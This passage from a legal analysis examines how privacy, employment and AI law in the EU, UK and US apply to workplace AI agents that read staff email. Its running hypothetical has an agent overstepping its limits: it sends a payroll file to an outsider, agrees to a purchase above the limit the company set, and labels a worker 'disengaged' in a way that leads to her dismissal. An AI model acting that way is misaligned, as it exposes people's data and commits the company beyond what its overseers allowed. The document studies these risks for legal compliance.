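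The French authorities are less confident that the roles are easy to assign. In a joint note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its AI and digital council (CIANum) agree that it must always be possible to identify a controller. But they warn that an agent may call on other agents and outside services, which makes it hard to establish who caused a mistake such as an email to the wrong person.

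The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is blunter. Its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agentic AI, says that organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent. In the running example, all three regulators would probably start with the company.

The company may also be responsible for a tool it did not choose. EU regulators generally treat employees who handle data for their work as part of the employer, and as controllers only if they use the data for their own purposes. An account manager in Madrid who connects an outside tool to answer clients faster is probably still acting for the company.

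The AEPD calls a related problem "BYOAgentic", short for "Build Your Own Agentic". Simple design tools let untrained staff build agents outside the organisation's policies. The ICO adds that employees may create an agent for one task and delete it soon afterwards, which makes it hard for the company's data protection officer to know what happened to the data.

### Why consent rarely works

Consent, the best known of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing, must be freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, concluded in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work that employees are almost never free to refuse their employer. The ICO takes a similar view in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers.

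Consent might work for a drafting assistant that employees can decline without any disadvantage, but it would cover only their own data, not that of the people who write to them. The account holder's consent, which is the employer's best protection under the US Wiretap Act, therefore offers little protection under European data protection law.

Another legal basis covers processing necessary for a contract with the person. It is narrow, because the EU's Court of Justice requires the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. An employer needs bank details to pay a salary, but it can employ someone without having AI read her mail. Most private employers will therefore have to rely on *legitimate interests*.

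### Legitimate interests, step by step

To rely on legitimate interests, an employer has to pass a three-step test. It identifies a legitimate interest, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and checks that the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh that interest. The employer has to repeat the test for each purpose, because the result can differ between tasks that the same agent performs.

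Suppose the company's purpose is to help staff answer business mail faster.

1. **The interest.** Saving working time is lawful and specific enough. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' data to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify. "Finding insights in our communications" would be too vague.
2. **Necessity.** The company must ask whether something less intrusive would work about as well. To draft a reply, the agent needs the relevant thread and perhaps some of the employee's earlier mail with the same client. It does not need 400 mailboxes. Sorting new mail requires wider access, but not to years of old messages or to the mailbox that receives complaints. The company's current set-up probably fails at this step.
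3. **The balance.** The company then weighs how private the messages are, what people expect and what could happen to them. If the agent opens only the thread an employee is working on, deletes its working copy and reports nothing to her manager, the balance probably favours the company. It shifts against the company if managers can search the summaries.

The company would find the "disengaged" label much harder to justify under the GDPR, even if the EU's AI Act does not ban it. An employer has a legitimate interest in knowing whether its staff are unhappy, but it can ask them. Tone is also weak evidence of commitment, and the label could damage the worker's career without her knowing why. Processing personal data without a valid legal basis can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

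Article 87 of Spain's 2018 data protection act also limits why an employer may access the content that staff produce on company devices. It may do so only to check that staff are meeting their obligations or to protect the devices, and helping staff answer mail faster serves neither purpose. The company could argue that the article covers employers inspecting staff content, not a tool that helps an employee with her own work. That argument is reasonable for an assistant in one employee's account, but much weaker for an agent that covers every mailbox and reports to managers. Article 87 also requires the employer to involve workers' representatives in setting the rules for using its devices.

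### *Bărbulescu* and the balance at work

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights listed factors for courts to use in judging whether an employer's monitoring has gone too far. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then showed him 45 pages of transcripts, which included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

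The court held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. He had known about the ban on personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. The court added that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. The California courts gave such rules more weight in *TBG* and *Holmes*.

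The judgment tells national courts to consider six factors. They apply to the running example as follows:

- **Notice.** The employer should explain the monitoring clearly and in advance. A general warning that it "may monitor email" would not tell the Madrid staff that software reads and summarises every message.
- **Extent.** Reading content is more intrusive than recording who wrote to whom, and it matters how long the monitoring lasts and how many people see the results. The agent reads everything indefinitely, although few people may see its output.
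- **Reasons.** Reading content requires a stronger justification. Investigating a suspected leak is a better reason than saving time.
- **Alternatives.** The employer should consider whether it could achieve its aim without opening the full content of messages.
- **Consequences.** A draft reply does the employee little harm, whereas a label can lead to discipline.
- **Safeguards.** In particular, the employer should not be able to open the content of messages unless it has told the employee beforehand that it might.

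The judgment binds only states, but national courts apply its factors to private employers. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court upheld a search of an employee's work email by Inditex, the owner of Zara. The company's policy banned personal use and allowed monitoring. Someone had also found, by chance, copies of bank transfers from a supplier to the employee, and the company searched its server with keywords to avoid reading everything. An inbox agent, by contrast, reads everyone's mail before anyone suspects anything.

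The Working Party's 2017 opinion advises employers to prevent misuse instead of watching for it, and to give staff private spaces that the employer will open only in exceptional circumstances. For an inbox agent, such a space could be a folder that the software cannot open. The ICO's 2023 guidance tells UK employers to choose the least intrusive method of monitoring and inform their workers, and warns that people expect more privacy when they work from home.

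### An open-ended task and an open mailbox

Under the GDPR's *purpose limitation* principle, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Because an agent can handle almost any request, a company may be tempted to state a purpose as broad as "improving productivity". The ICO warns against this and recommends a separate purpose for each stage of the processing. "Drafting replies to clients when the account manager asks" would be specific enough. Grading the account manager's mood would then clearly be a new purpose, which the company must justify separately.

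*Minimisation* requires the company to use only the personal data it needs for the purpose. To illustrate the difficulty, CNIL and CIANum describe a user who gives an agent access to a work mailbox, a calendar and shared documents. The agent consults all of them to answer one request. Some of what it finds may be unnecessary, but it can still save that information in its memory or send it to an outside service.

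The companies and experts that the ICO consulted disagreed about how to set an agent's access. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can open for each purpose. Others preferred broad access from the start, arguing that an agent with more context learns and performs better. That may be true, but the ICO's position is that the law requires a justifiable reason for the access, and an organisation may not grant it just because the information might be useful later.

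The AEPD gives more technical detail. It wants employers to apply a "need to know" rule to agents and to divide an agent's memory by task, case or user. It also applies data minimisation to each step of a task. For example, an agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check the grammar of a reply. It needs the name to send the reply, but it doesn't need to analyse the text at that step. Few employers could build these controls themselves, so they are most useful as a list of questions for vendors.

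### How much freedom the regulators would allow

The regulators differ most over what an agent may do without a person's approval. The AEPD recommends the "Rule of 2", which began as a security rule for web browsers. An agent may have at most two of these three abilities at once:

- it processes content from sources the company does not control;
- it can reach sensitive information;
- it acts automatically.

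The AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to email. It says employers should not let the agent combine three abilities: accepting mail from anyone, accessing sensitive information without restriction, and replying automatically. The agent in the running example has all three. Removing the first is impractical because anyone can write to an office address, and removing the second is difficult because the mailbox is full of sensitive information. The realistic solution is to remove the third by having a person approve each action. That person has to actually review each action, and an "Approve All" button makes careful review less likely. The AEPD also warns employers not to put all the blame for a badly designed system on the person who supervises it.

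CNIL and CIANum would rank actions by risk, so that an agent might summarise a thread without approval but need it before deleting messages or sending data outside the organisation. Users could choose some of the actions that need approval and would have a button to stop the agent. This is more flexible than the Rule of 2, but it depends on someone ranking the actions correctly, and an email to a client that seems routine may have the wrong file attached.

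The Dutch data protection authority went further in February, although its warning covers a narrower group of products. The warning, dated February 12, concerns major security risks in "AI agents such as OpenClaw", according to an answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Users of this open-source software give it full access to their computers, including email and files, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse for hackers*. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the authority called such tools a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep them off sensitive systems. An office mailbox would normally count as a sensitive system. The warning is directly relevant to an employee who connects OpenClaw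 to her work account, but it does not necessarily extend to a managed product such as Copilot.

| Regulator | Status of the document | Access to data | Acting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO (January) | Early thinking, expressly not guidance | Only what a defined purpose requires | The organisation decides how much risk to accept and remains responsible |
| AEPD (February) | Guidelines | "Need to know" rules for each use | Not if the agent also handles uncontrolled content and can reach sensitive information |
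| Dutch authority (February) | Public warning about OpenClaw and similar tools | None on sensitive systems | Advises against using these tools on such systems at all |
| CNIL and CIANum (July) | Exploratory note with proposals | The user chooses what the agent can open | Not for critical actions |

None of these documents creates new law. The ICO says in *Next steps* that its report should not be treated as an explanation of what it expects from organisations, and that it is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. CNIL and CIANum reported in July that the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission were drafting guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, expected by the end of 2026. They also suggested that the Board write recommendations specifically for agents. Until it does, the Madrid office should work from the AEPD's guidelines.

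The payroll file shows why approval matters. If it contained data about the Madrid staff, sending it to a stranger was a *personal data breach*. The company must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the employees if the risk to them is high. If only the agent's log recorded the mistake, the company might argue that it was not yet aware. But the GDPR requires suitable security measures, and an employer that never checks what its agent sends would struggle to show that it had them.

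### Sensitive data that nobody was looking for

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain kinds of data, including data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The agent will find such data in almost any mailbox, for example in a sick note or a message to a union representative.

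Two rulings by the Court of Justice make this harder for employers. In 2022 the court held that Article 9 covers information that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly, such as a spouse's name that indicates a person's sexual orientation. The note about organising over pay might therefore be covered if it suggests that its author belongs to a union. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

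Read literally, the 2023 ruling could make it unlawful to run an ordinary mail server, and a court would probably try to avoid that result. The company could argue that its agent, like the server, merely handles whatever people choose to send. This argument is plausible if the agent is drafting a reply to a supplier, but it fails if the agent extracts a sensitive fact and saves it, for instance by recording in a profile that a worker is often ill.

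The exceptions help only in particular situations. One covers duties under employment law, which could apply when the company investigates the harassment complaint. Another covers legal claims. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent at work. The ICO wants organisations to assess in advance whether an agent could infer sensitive data, even if its task does not require such data. If it could, they need either an Article 9 exception or technical measures to prevent those inferences. The AEPD suggests filters that look for sensitive data passing between the steps of a task. An employer could also exclude whole mailboxes, such as those of the company doctor and the union representatives, which is simpler and easier to check.

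### What the people who write in can demand

A correspondent has her own rights against the company, whatever the account holder has agreed to. The company must tell her what it does with her data, and if she supplied the data by writing to the company, it should tell her when it receives them. It can put a privacy notice on its website and link to it in every email, although a stranger's first message may arrive before she has seen either. The company should normally inform people who appear only in someone else's message, such as the man accused in the harassment complaint, within a month. Exceptions apply, for example where telling them would take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the purpose of the processing. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their data and so cannot exercise their rights.

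The correspondent can also ask for a copy of her data, which would include what the agent wrote about her in a summary. The company may withhold parts whose disclosure would harm someone else's rights. For example, if the accused man asks for the summary of the complaint, the company could remove details that identify a witness. Employees who use the agent can also request their data, and the AEPD notes that a request may cover the prompts they typed.

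Because the company relies on legitimate interests, the correspondent can object to the processing on grounds relating to her situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In practice, it needs a way to make the agent skip one person's messages in every mailbox, and it should check that the product can do this before buying it.

Deletion may be the hardest request to carry out. CNIL and CIANum describe a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and cannot tell whether the agent's memory still contains the data. Copilot's saved "memories" raise the same problem. Correction can also be difficult because, as the ICO explains, UK law defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". A worker could have a summary corrected if it says she missed a deadline she had met, but if it calls her "disengaged",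 the company might defend that as an opinion.

### The impact assessment

A controller must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The Working Party listed nine signs of high risk and advised that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A company-wide inbox agent shows at least four: it uses new technology, monitors people systematically, handles sensitive data, and affects employees, who are in a weak position to object. The "disengaged" label is a form of scoring people, which is a fifth sign.

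The AEPD says that using an agent does not automatically require an assessment, because the risk depends on the task. That exception could help a company whose agent only sorts newsletters, but not the company in the running example.

The assessment has to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. Much of this repeats the work on legitimate interests, so it makes sense to do both together. For the Madrid office, the measures might include:

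- limiting the agent to the accounts of staff who use it;
- excluding mailboxes that receive complaints or medical information;
- requiring approval before anything leaves the company;
- removing the function that grades tone.

If a high risk remains after all this, the company must consult the authority before it switches the agent on. Where appropriate, it should also ask employees or their representatives for their views. The AEPD suggests introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, which would let the company test its assumptions before the agent reaches every mailbox.

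### Works councils and platform workers

If the company opened an office in Berlin and its staff elected a works council, which represents employees, the company might need the council's agreement to introduce the agent. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to cover any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2022 it applied the rule to the introduction of Microsoft Office 365. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI.

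A 2024 decision by the Hamburg Labour Court shows one limit of this right. The court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what staff typed. An inbox agent that the employer installs is different because the employer can usually access its logs and stored summaries.

An employer that has an agreement with its works council must still comply with the GDPR. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German company that had transferred employees' data to its American parent to test the personnel software Workday. The court held that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including necessity, and that courts can review them fully.

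Spanish works councils have weaker rights and cannot veto the agent. An employer must tell them the parameters and rules behind any algorithm that affects decisions about working conditions or employment, and must consult them before introducing new systems for supervising work. The "disengaged" label would fall under the duty to inform, but an assistant that only drafts replies probably would not.

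The EU has stricter rules for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, a platform may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. The directive also bans processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state and using data to predict whether they will exercise fundamental rights, such as the right to join a union. A platform cannot avoid these bans by showing a legitimate interest or obtaining consent.

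On a delivery platform, the directive would probably prohibit the agent from reading a private exchange between two couriers about organising over pay. It would also prohibit the "disengaged" label if a court considered disengagement a psychological state. The Madrid office is not a platform, so its staff rely on the GDPR's balancing test and Spanish law. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar limits for all workers.

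## When the agent's output decides someone's job

Suppose the worker the agent labelled "disengaged" loses her job. The agent had sent her manager a list of staff with a recommendation beside each name, and the manager clicked "approve" next to hers without opening any messages. She will argue that the software made the decision, while the company will point to the manager's approval. Several laws restrict automated decisions, but they set different thresholds, so that approval may protect the company under some laws and not others.

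### "Solely" automated in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a dismissal clearly does. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. These exceptions don't help the Madrid office much. It can employ people without letting software choose whom to dismiss, and consent is rarely valid between an employer and its staff. The dispute would therefore be about whether the dismissal was based "solely" on automated processing.

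An automated decision stays within Article 22 if a person approves it only as a formality. EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not show what those reviewers knew or how they had reached their conclusions. The court considered the reviewers' role little more than symbolic.

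In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply before the final decision, when a score is calculated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not effectively find out what had happened, because the lender often cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

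On this reasoning, the "disengaged" label could be the decision, whoever signed the dismissal letter. The company could reply that SCHUFA and the lender were separate businesses, whereas it runs the agent itself and can answer the worker's questions. The difference is real, but a court would probably not accept it as a defence, because the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly. The worker's best evidence might be the company's own records. If they showed that managers had approved 49 of the agent's last 50 recommendations, the company would find it hard to argue that the managers did not draw strongly on the agent's output.

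She can also ask how the agent reached its conclusion. In a 2025 case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. An employer cannot give that explanation if its vendor cannot say why the model labeled someone disengaged.

The United Kingdom replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. The manager's click would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

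Failing it has milder consequences than in the EU. An employer in London may let software make the decision if it tells the worker about it, lets her respond, and gives her a way to contest it and have a person intervene. The old prohibition survives, with narrow exceptions, for decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data such as health information. Because partial reliance is enough, the employer could lose the benefit of the more relaxed rule if an inbox agent read the worker's emails about her medical treatment and their tone lowered her rating.

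### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions apply to employers from January 1, 2027, if they are large enough to fall under the state's consumer privacy law. They cover technology that replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase sounds broad, but the agency defined it to mean using the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

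1. she knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. she reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. she has the authority to make or change the decision.

The manager had the authority but reviewed nothing, so the regulations would cover the dismissal. The company would have to notify staff before using the agent this way, and let them opt out or else let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. On request, it would have to explain the agent's logic and how the company used the output. None of these duties would apply if the manager had read the messages and weighed them properly, which gives employers a strong reason to make their managers do so.

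Separate civil rights regulations in California, in force since October 2025, prohibit employers from using automated systems that discriminate on protected grounds. Employers must also keep the related records for four years. Both rules apply no matter how carefully a manager reviewed the output.

### SB 947, provision by provision

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, deals directly with discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), it applies to public and private employers of any size.

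#### Which software it covers

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an automated decision system must produce "simplified" output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output to assist or replace human discretion, and it must materially affect people. The label "disengaged" is a classification, and a recommendation to dismiss someone is plainly covered too.

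The statute's exclusions include spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software and databases. The spam filter exclusion should not cover an inbox agent that rates employees, even if the agent also blocks junk mail. The exclusion for a "compilation of data" is more useful to the company. A table of how long each employee took to answer clients might qualify, but a ranking of staff by responsiveness would not. A written summary of someone's email is harder to classify. It is not a score, but the statute gives scores only as an example, and a summary that ends with "she seems to have lost interest" works much like a label.

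#### Uses it bans outright

An employer may not use such a system to infer an employee's protected status under the state's discrimination law, which includes race, religion, disability, medical conditions and sexual orientation. Mailboxes contain plenty of evidence about all of these. If an agent told a manager "she may be pregnant" to help plan promotions, the employer would probably violate the ban even if no one acted on the information. If the agent mentioned this unprompted in a summary, the employer could argue that it had not *used* the agent to infer anything.

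The Act also prohibits using a system to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The word "and" narrows the ban, because the June version had "or", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators. That version also banned systems that predict workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions if the employer meant to use the predictions in employment decisions. The committee cited Perceptryx as an example, which analyses surveys and personnel data to estimate how vulnerable a workplace is to union organising.

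Legislators removed the broader ban. In the running example, an agent that predicted who would join the campaign over pay might not violate this clause until the company acted against someone. A separate clause prohibits using a system to violate any labour or civil rights law, but the employee would then have to show that the company had violated that other law.

#### Corroboration by a person

The Act bars an employer from relying "solely" on the system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The Act defines neither word. The company might persuade a court that the decision was not solely automated because of the manager's click, but this would help little, because the label was the only reason for the dismissal. The company therefore relied on it at least primarily, and nobody corroborated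 the decision.

The reviewer can corroborate a decision with evidence such as performance evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. The reviewer can also use the data behind the output, in this case the emails. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The committee's analysis gives an example of why such a check matters. A company installed AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Anyone who watched the footage could have seen the mistake. Similarly, reading the messages that led an agent to label a worker "disengaged" might show that the worker had been writing about harassment.

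The final version is weaker than the June one, which required an independent investigation. The reviewer may now be the manager who wants to dismiss the employee, and may rely entirely on emails the agent has already interpreted. A reviewer who has just seen the label "disengaged" is likely to find signs of it. A careful employer would have the reviewer assess the employee's performance before seeing the label.

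#### Notice and a description of her data

An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must:

- state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- name a contact who can tell her more, including about her right to a description of her data;
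- state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

In the running example, the company could not truthfully make the second statement.

The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The employer must anonymise other people's information, so it would have to describe her messages to the client without identifying the client. The June version gave workers a copy of up to twelve months of data and required the employer to disclose the system's specific output and name the vendor. Under the final text, the worker might learn that software had used her email but never find out that it had labeled her "disengaged". SB 947 expressly leaves the privacy regulations in force, and they can fill this gap, but only if no person was properly involved in the decision.

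#### Burden of proof and penalties

An employee usually cannot see how her employer reached a decision, so SB 947 shifts the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the Act.

An employer could argue that an ordinary dismissal does not shift the burden, because the shift applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, while the rest of the Act refers to *termination*. "Deactivation" means closing a gig worker's account. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators deleted the word elsewhere when they limited the bill to employees. A court would probably treat it as a leftover, because the sentence containing it ends by requiring the employer to show that it complied when making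 the "disciplinary or termination decision".

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the company dismissed ten people with neither corroboration nor notice, and each failure counted as a separate violation, it would owe $10,000. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act and can seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. Legislators removed an earlier provision that let workers sue for damages. An employee might still try to sue under the Private Attorneys General Act or claim that her dismissal violated public policy, but no court has ruled on either approach.

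Even a small penalty makes a difference in California, because an employer there can normally dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Spanish and British employees depend less on rules about automation because they can often challenge a dismissal as unfair whether or not software was involved.

#### The union waiver

SB 947 does not apply to parties covered by a collective agreement that waives it in clear and unambiguous terms. The agreement must also set wages and working conditions and provide "protection from algorithmic management". A union can therefore trade the statutory procedure for a different protection, such as a ban on rating staff by their email. The Act does not specify how strong that protection must be. The company in the running example has no union in California, so it cannot use the waiver.

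### The veto and the arguments over the bill

Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, which the committee's analysis reproduces, he agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered even harmless tools. He also objected to the bill's restrictions on using customer ratings. SB 947 dropped the requirement to give notice before use and the limits on customer ratings, and concentrated on discipline and dismissal.

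The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the new bill with the Teamsters. Supporters told the committee that employers were already delegating such decisions, citing a survey by the careers website ResumeBuilder. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. One commercial website's survey is weak evidence of how common this is, but the argument for human review does not depend on it being common.

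The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said the bill would impose heavy compliance costs, expose small employers to expensive litigation and discourage tools that could reduce bias in decisions. They also complained that it undid compromises in SB 7. Legislators later narrowed the bill, and employees cannot sue under it directly, which weakens the litigation argument. The Chamber still opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

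The objection about workload is more persuasive for minor discipline than for dismissal. Managers could spend a lot of time writing a formal notice for every warning that began with an automated alert, but a sensible employer would check the evidence before dismissing someone anyway.

Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a "breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). Discrimination law already applies to algorithmic management, and Illinois has had a specific rule since January, so she overstated the gap when she said that employers currently face no rules on it.

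### The EU AI Act's employment category

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system before it makes any decision. Its high-risk category includes systems intended for decisions on promotion or termination and systems intended for monitoring or evaluating workers. These systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 57*, Future of Life Institute).

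The European Commission's *Employment* describes a law firm whose software scores junior lawyers partly on how quickly they answer email, then uses the score to allocate work. The Commission considers that system high-risk. A training tool that gives feedback only to the employee falls outside the high-risk category. An agent that reports an employee as "disengaged" to a manager who decides on dismissals is much closer to the law firm's software than to the training tool.

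The manager's click would not change this. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test under the draft guidelines is whether the system materially influences the decision, even if a manager is formally responsible for it. The Act's exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks do not apply to a system that profiles people.

Classification also depends on what the vendor intends the system to do. If an employer lets a general assistant choose whom to dismiss despite a vendor's warning against such uses, like the one Microsoft gives for Cowork, the employer may take on the Act's heavier duties as the system's provider, including technical documentation and testing. It may also have to meet those duties without the vendor's help, because the vendor does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn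 its product into a high-risk system.

An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the system makes or helps make a decision about someone, the employer must tell them it is being used. If the decision seriously affects them, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations*.

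These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets December 2, 2027 as the new date for employment systems. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

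Systems already in use on that date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. The Madrid office could therefore avoid the new duties for a while by installing its agent early. This would be risky, because vendors update these products often and the amendment does not define how large a change counts as significant. The GDPR applies to the agent in the meantime.

### Illinois, Colorado and New York

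Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge, even if the AI is not the sole or primary basis for the decision. It also prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not the employer intended it. A worker who received no notice could complain about that even if her manager had spent a week reviewing her case. To challenge the dismissal itself, she would have to connect the agent's label to a protected characteristic. For example, she might show that the agent rated people who write in a second language as less engaged.

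Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers software that materially influences important decisions, including employment decisions. It drops the earlier general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on giving notice, explaining unfavourable decisions, correcting wrong data and providing human review. The state's attorney general enforces it.

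The company's New York staff have less protection, because New York City's law on automated tools covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

President Trump wants a single national policy on AI in place of state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal statute to override state laws. It listed areas the statute should leave to the states, including child safety but not employment.

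An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one through *preemption*, the rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and a court can strike one down if it violates the Constitution. The Justice Department asked a court to do that in April 2026, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 law. Colorado replaced that law the following month.

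The day before Newsom signed SB 947, Trump hosted AI executives who had made what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). A voluntary agreement does not displace state law. SB 947 takes effect in July unless Congress or a court intervenes, so an employer that delays preparing in the hope of preemption is taking a risk. Even a federal AI statute might leave general employment and discrimination laws in place.

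### The dismissal under each law

The table compares a manager who only clicked "approve" with one who read the worker's messages, checked other evidence and had the authority to disagree. Each row covers a worker employed where that row's law applies.

| Law | Applies from | The manager only clicked | The manager reviewed the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Now | Probably unlawful | Probably outside Article 22, unless the manager still drew strongly on the label |
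| UK rules on automated decisions | February 2026 | Lawful with safeguards, but mostly prohibited if the label drew on sensitive data | Outside these rules |
| California privacy regulations | January 1, 2027 | The company owes notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | Unlawful | Lawful if the evidence supports the label; notice required if the label was the main basis |
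| EU AI Act | December 2, 2027 | Probably high-risk; the company also failed to provide proper oversight | Probably still high-risk, so the duties to inform and explain apply |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | January 1, 2026 | Notice required; unlawful if the effect was discriminatory | The same |
| Colorado's 2026 law | January 1, 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Probably the same, if the label materially influenced the result |

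## When a message the agent sends binds the employer

Suppose the supplier in the running example offers 100 office chairs for $50,000. The company has told its agent not to pay more than $40,000, but the agent replies, "Agreed, please go ahead." Contract law generally judges an agreement by how a reasonable reader would understand each side's words, so a limit known only to the company does not change the meaning of the reply. The company can still argue that the reply was not its own. A court could answer that argument by comparing the agent to an employee with limited authority or treating it as company equipment.

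### Authority and what the supplier could see

If a human purchasing manager had sent the reply, the company would probably have to buy the chairs. She would have lacked actual authority to pay $50,000, but she would have had apparent authority, because suppliers reasonably assume that a purchasing manager may agree to purchases, and the company created that impression by giving her the job.

The impression of authority has to come from the company, so it would not be enough on its own if the agent wrote "I am authorised to approve this". A supplier also cannot rely on apparent authority if it knows about the limit or has good reason to suspect one. Even then, the company can bind itself through *ratification*, which means approving the deal afterwards, for example by keeping and using the chairs.

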